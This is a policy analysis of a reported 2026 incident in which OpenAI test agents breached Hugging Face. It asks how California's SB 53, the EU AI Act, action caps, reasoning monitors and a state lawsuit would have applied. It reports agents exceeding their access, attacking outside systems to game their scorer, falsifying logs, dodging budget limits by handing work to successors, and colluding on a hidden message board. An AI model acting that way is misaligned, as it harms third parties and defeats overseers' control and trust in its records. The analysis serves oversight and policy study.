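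OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

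Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop the run.
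- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

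OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day it changes "could" to "should". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's wording, but the inference is fair because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had kept the tests stopped after the outage, this attack would not have happened.

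The evidence about what the agents did is better than the evidence about why nobody stopped them. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, examined mostly the week from 7 to 13 July and had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts. It did not investigate the company's response. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which California is now suing over them.

The table shows how each kind of rule would have worked.

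| Rule | Did it apply? | When would it have acted? | What would it have required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To OpenAI, very probably; to the break-in, apparently not | Before the tests | A published safety plan and summaries of internal risks, but no incident report |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's proposed changes | Not yet law; depends on the model's training compute | During training and testing | Monitoring for serious incidents and stronger security |
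| California's November recommendations | Not yet law | During training and testing, and in an emergency | Independent testing, verified containment and shutdown on the state's order |
| EU AI Act | Probably, though the research model may be outside it | After OpenAI discovered the break-in | A report to the EU's AI Office |
| Cap on each agent's actions | No such law | Whenever an agent reached its cap | Human review of that agent |
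| Limits on internal measures | No such law | During training | An investigation, or a limit on use |
| Rules for companies that spend heavily on AI | Not yet law | Before and during the tests | Procedures for reporting alerts and stopping tests |
| California's nuisance and unfair competition laws | The state says so; no court has decided | Four months afterwards | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and repayment of profits |

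### California's threshold and its definition of an incident

SB 53 very probably covered OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that outside analysts already thought OpenAI had a model above 10^26 operations, and one such model makes a company a frontier developer under the law. OpenAI's revenue also puts it in the law's stricter tier. Its safety plan therefore had to address the internal use of frontier models, and it had to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

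The law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But under the law, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far beyond the scale of the break-in.

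The incident might have fitted another SB 53 category, which covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified entries. A regulator could have used these findings to argue that the category applied, but nobody seems to have done so. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules.

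Anthropic's McCandlish blames the compute threshold for leaving the break-in outside the rules, and has cited a California review in support. That explanation works only if the research model took less than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI gives no figure and calls the model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". If the model was below the threshold, the model-specific parts of SB 53 did not apply to it. But even with a threshold of 10^25, OpenAI would have had little or nothing to report, because nobody was hurt. So the definition of an incident was at least as large a gap as the threshold.

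A duty to report would also have changed little in this case. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed this publicly. The duty would matter more for incidents that a company would rather not disclose.

### Two proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin quotes OpenAI's definition, under which an incident is serious if a model's behaviour could defeat a third party's defences and expose that party's private data. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

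This definition would have covered the break-in without requiring a death. But it is narrow. After attacking Hugging Face, the same group of agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, which would not count because OpenAI is not a third party. The amended law would still apply only to frontier models, so whether it covered the research model would depend on the unpublished compute figure. McCandlish's objection to the threshold is strong here for that reason.

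The request also serves OpenAI's interests. The company had already started to pay for these safeguards, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an executive, Darren Kimura, who doubts that competitors could absorb the cost as easily. That is a reason to examine which companies the amendment would cover, but a weak reason to reject monitoring.

The review McCandlish cited is apparently the one California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November. Governor Newsom had ordered it in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat AI companies' security protocols. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the agency as outside experts.

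The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations that go well beyond OpenAI's request. The state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", and independent testers would check models at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build better AI.

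The list contains no compute figure. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the threshold problem would disappear, but a three-person startup would need the same independent tests as OpenAI, which is a much larger problem. Legislators would probably have to bring back some size test. They may have to decide soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

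Of these measures, independent checks on containment would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in. Agents had been getting around the controls since May, so a competent tester would have had weeks to find the weakness. A shutdown order would have come too late, because OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until a week after the main intrusion had ended.

### The European reporting dispute

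The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In an August article on the missed signals, Constantin warned that this duty might not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (October 2026) that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be. They also note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in.

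The two views are probably compatible. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that put a model on the European market. The research model was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol was. Agents running on Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, the duty to report depended on a detail that had little to do with the danger. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, the same servers could have been compromised with no clear duty to report it to the EU.

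European law applies to models that are on the market, and the most dangerous period for this model came before it was placed there. Compute was not the difficulty, since a model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol would very probably exceed the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In July the Commission also could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report.

### A cap on each agent's actions

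A cap of 1,000 actions per agent would have let the 700 agents in the attack take 700,000 actions in total before anyone had to approve more. The cap also wouldn't have limited their reasoning, and OpenAI found that they used an enormous amount of it.

The agents had also found a way around a similar limit. The agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its computing budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR estimates that the successor, during its active periods, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. An agent close to a cap on actions could hand off its work in the same way.

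Osogami proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, but OpenAI didn't know that its agents were cooperating. A counter that relied on the official set-up would have treated them as 1,200 separate agents. The safe alternative is to count every agent in the same test as one group, but with tens of thousands of agents, a group limit of 1,000 actions would stop the test before most of them had acted.

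A limit based on time looks more promising. The message board used in the attack appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. If OpenAI had paused the test every 24 hours and had someone read a sample of the transcripts from agents using the board, the reviewer would have had at least two chances to see what the agents were planning. The falsified entries that METR found were small, so most of the record was usable.

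Human review alone isn't enough. On 27 June, people investigated an alert and found the agents' message board, but still let the run continue. A rule would have to state what reviewers must look for and which findings require the test to stop.

### What monitors and internal measures could have revealed

Many of the agents wrote down what they were doing. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but continued. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

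That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used findings from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour for at least part of its retrospective analysis. A monitor built in June would not have had those improvements. Even so, agents that openly discuss breaking into another company are not hard to detect.

There were also warning signs during training. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission. A rule requiring developers to track how often agents did this and investigate any increase could have led to action weeks before the July tests.

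The incident is also relevant to Boddy and Joseph's idea of measuring how persistently a model pursues a goal. Before the break-in, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents kept going where they should have given up. A test that gave a model an impossible task and measured how far it went would have been useful. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely in such cases, which is close to Microsoft's draft rule that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

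But a measurement taken in one setting can be badly wrong for another. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in one of every 100 research runs and one of every 10,000 runs as a product. An inspector who watched 300 runs of the product would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A rule that tested only the finished product would therefore have missed the problem.

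Measuring a single agent would also have missed how the agents influenced each other. One agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the board and refused to take part. Identical copies of a model can behave very differently depending on what other agents tell them, so an inspector would need to test them in groups.

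### Duties on the company's internal testing

Much of what went wrong was organisational. The team that saw the message board in May did not convey its significance to the leaders who handled the outage in July, and no rule required the staff on call in June to stop the run. No threshold or test of the model would have fixed this. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to address this kind of failure by regulating the company, and OpenAI would almost certainly meet their trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending.

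The duties could resemble the rules OpenAI has since adopted. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff might well have stopped the June run under such a rule. But OpenAI set these rules itself and can relax them when a competitor gets ahead.

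They also delay development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. One argument for a legal duty is that competitors would face similar delays.

A rule triggered by spending can still impose unsuitable duties. The delay in California's SB 27 bill would have had no effect here, because it doesn't apply to testing. The bill's cap on research compute might have led to fewer or smaller tests, but a well-funded company could still have run this one.

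### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Neither depends on how much compute the model used or whether OpenAI had released it.

In part of its unfair competition claim, California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state would have to show that such statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, so the claim is much easier to bring than a criminal charge of hacking.

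The nuisance claim is harder to prove. California generally has to show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. OpenAI can answer that its agents attacked a few companies' systems, not the public. The state argues that the danger is wider and continuing, and says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The seriousness of those cases will matter a great deal, and the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

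The two sides will also argue over whether the attack was foreseeable. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in May, June and July are strong evidence for that. In OpenAI's favour, the agents relied partly on previously unknown software flaws. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published account is that it found out from its own alert on 19 July.

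Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If California wins, a court could set rules for how OpenAI tests its models. A case about conduct would then have led to regulation of a developer, though the rules would cover only OpenAI and would come after the harm.

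### How other incidents would test the rules

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But nobody has published how many such tests the companies run, so even the figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI can't be turned into a rate. A legislature can learn from one break-in that a rule has a gap, but not how often the gap matters or how many incidents the rule has prevented.

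The rules would rank differently for the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Published accounts suggest that a single agent was responsible. If so, it had no other agents to share the work with, and a cap on its actions could have been more useful than at Hugging Face. A reporting deadline would also have mattered more, because Services Australia did not hear of the breach for 84 days, while Hugging Face found the intruders itself within days.

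The Hugging Face case is also a favourable case for rules on large developers, because one rich company owned the models, ran the test, kept the transcripts and chose to publish its findings. If a criminal had used several hundred copies of an open-weight model to attack the same target, there would have been no company test to monitor and no developer able to stop the attack. Hugging Face's own defences would then have mattered far more than any rule in the table.
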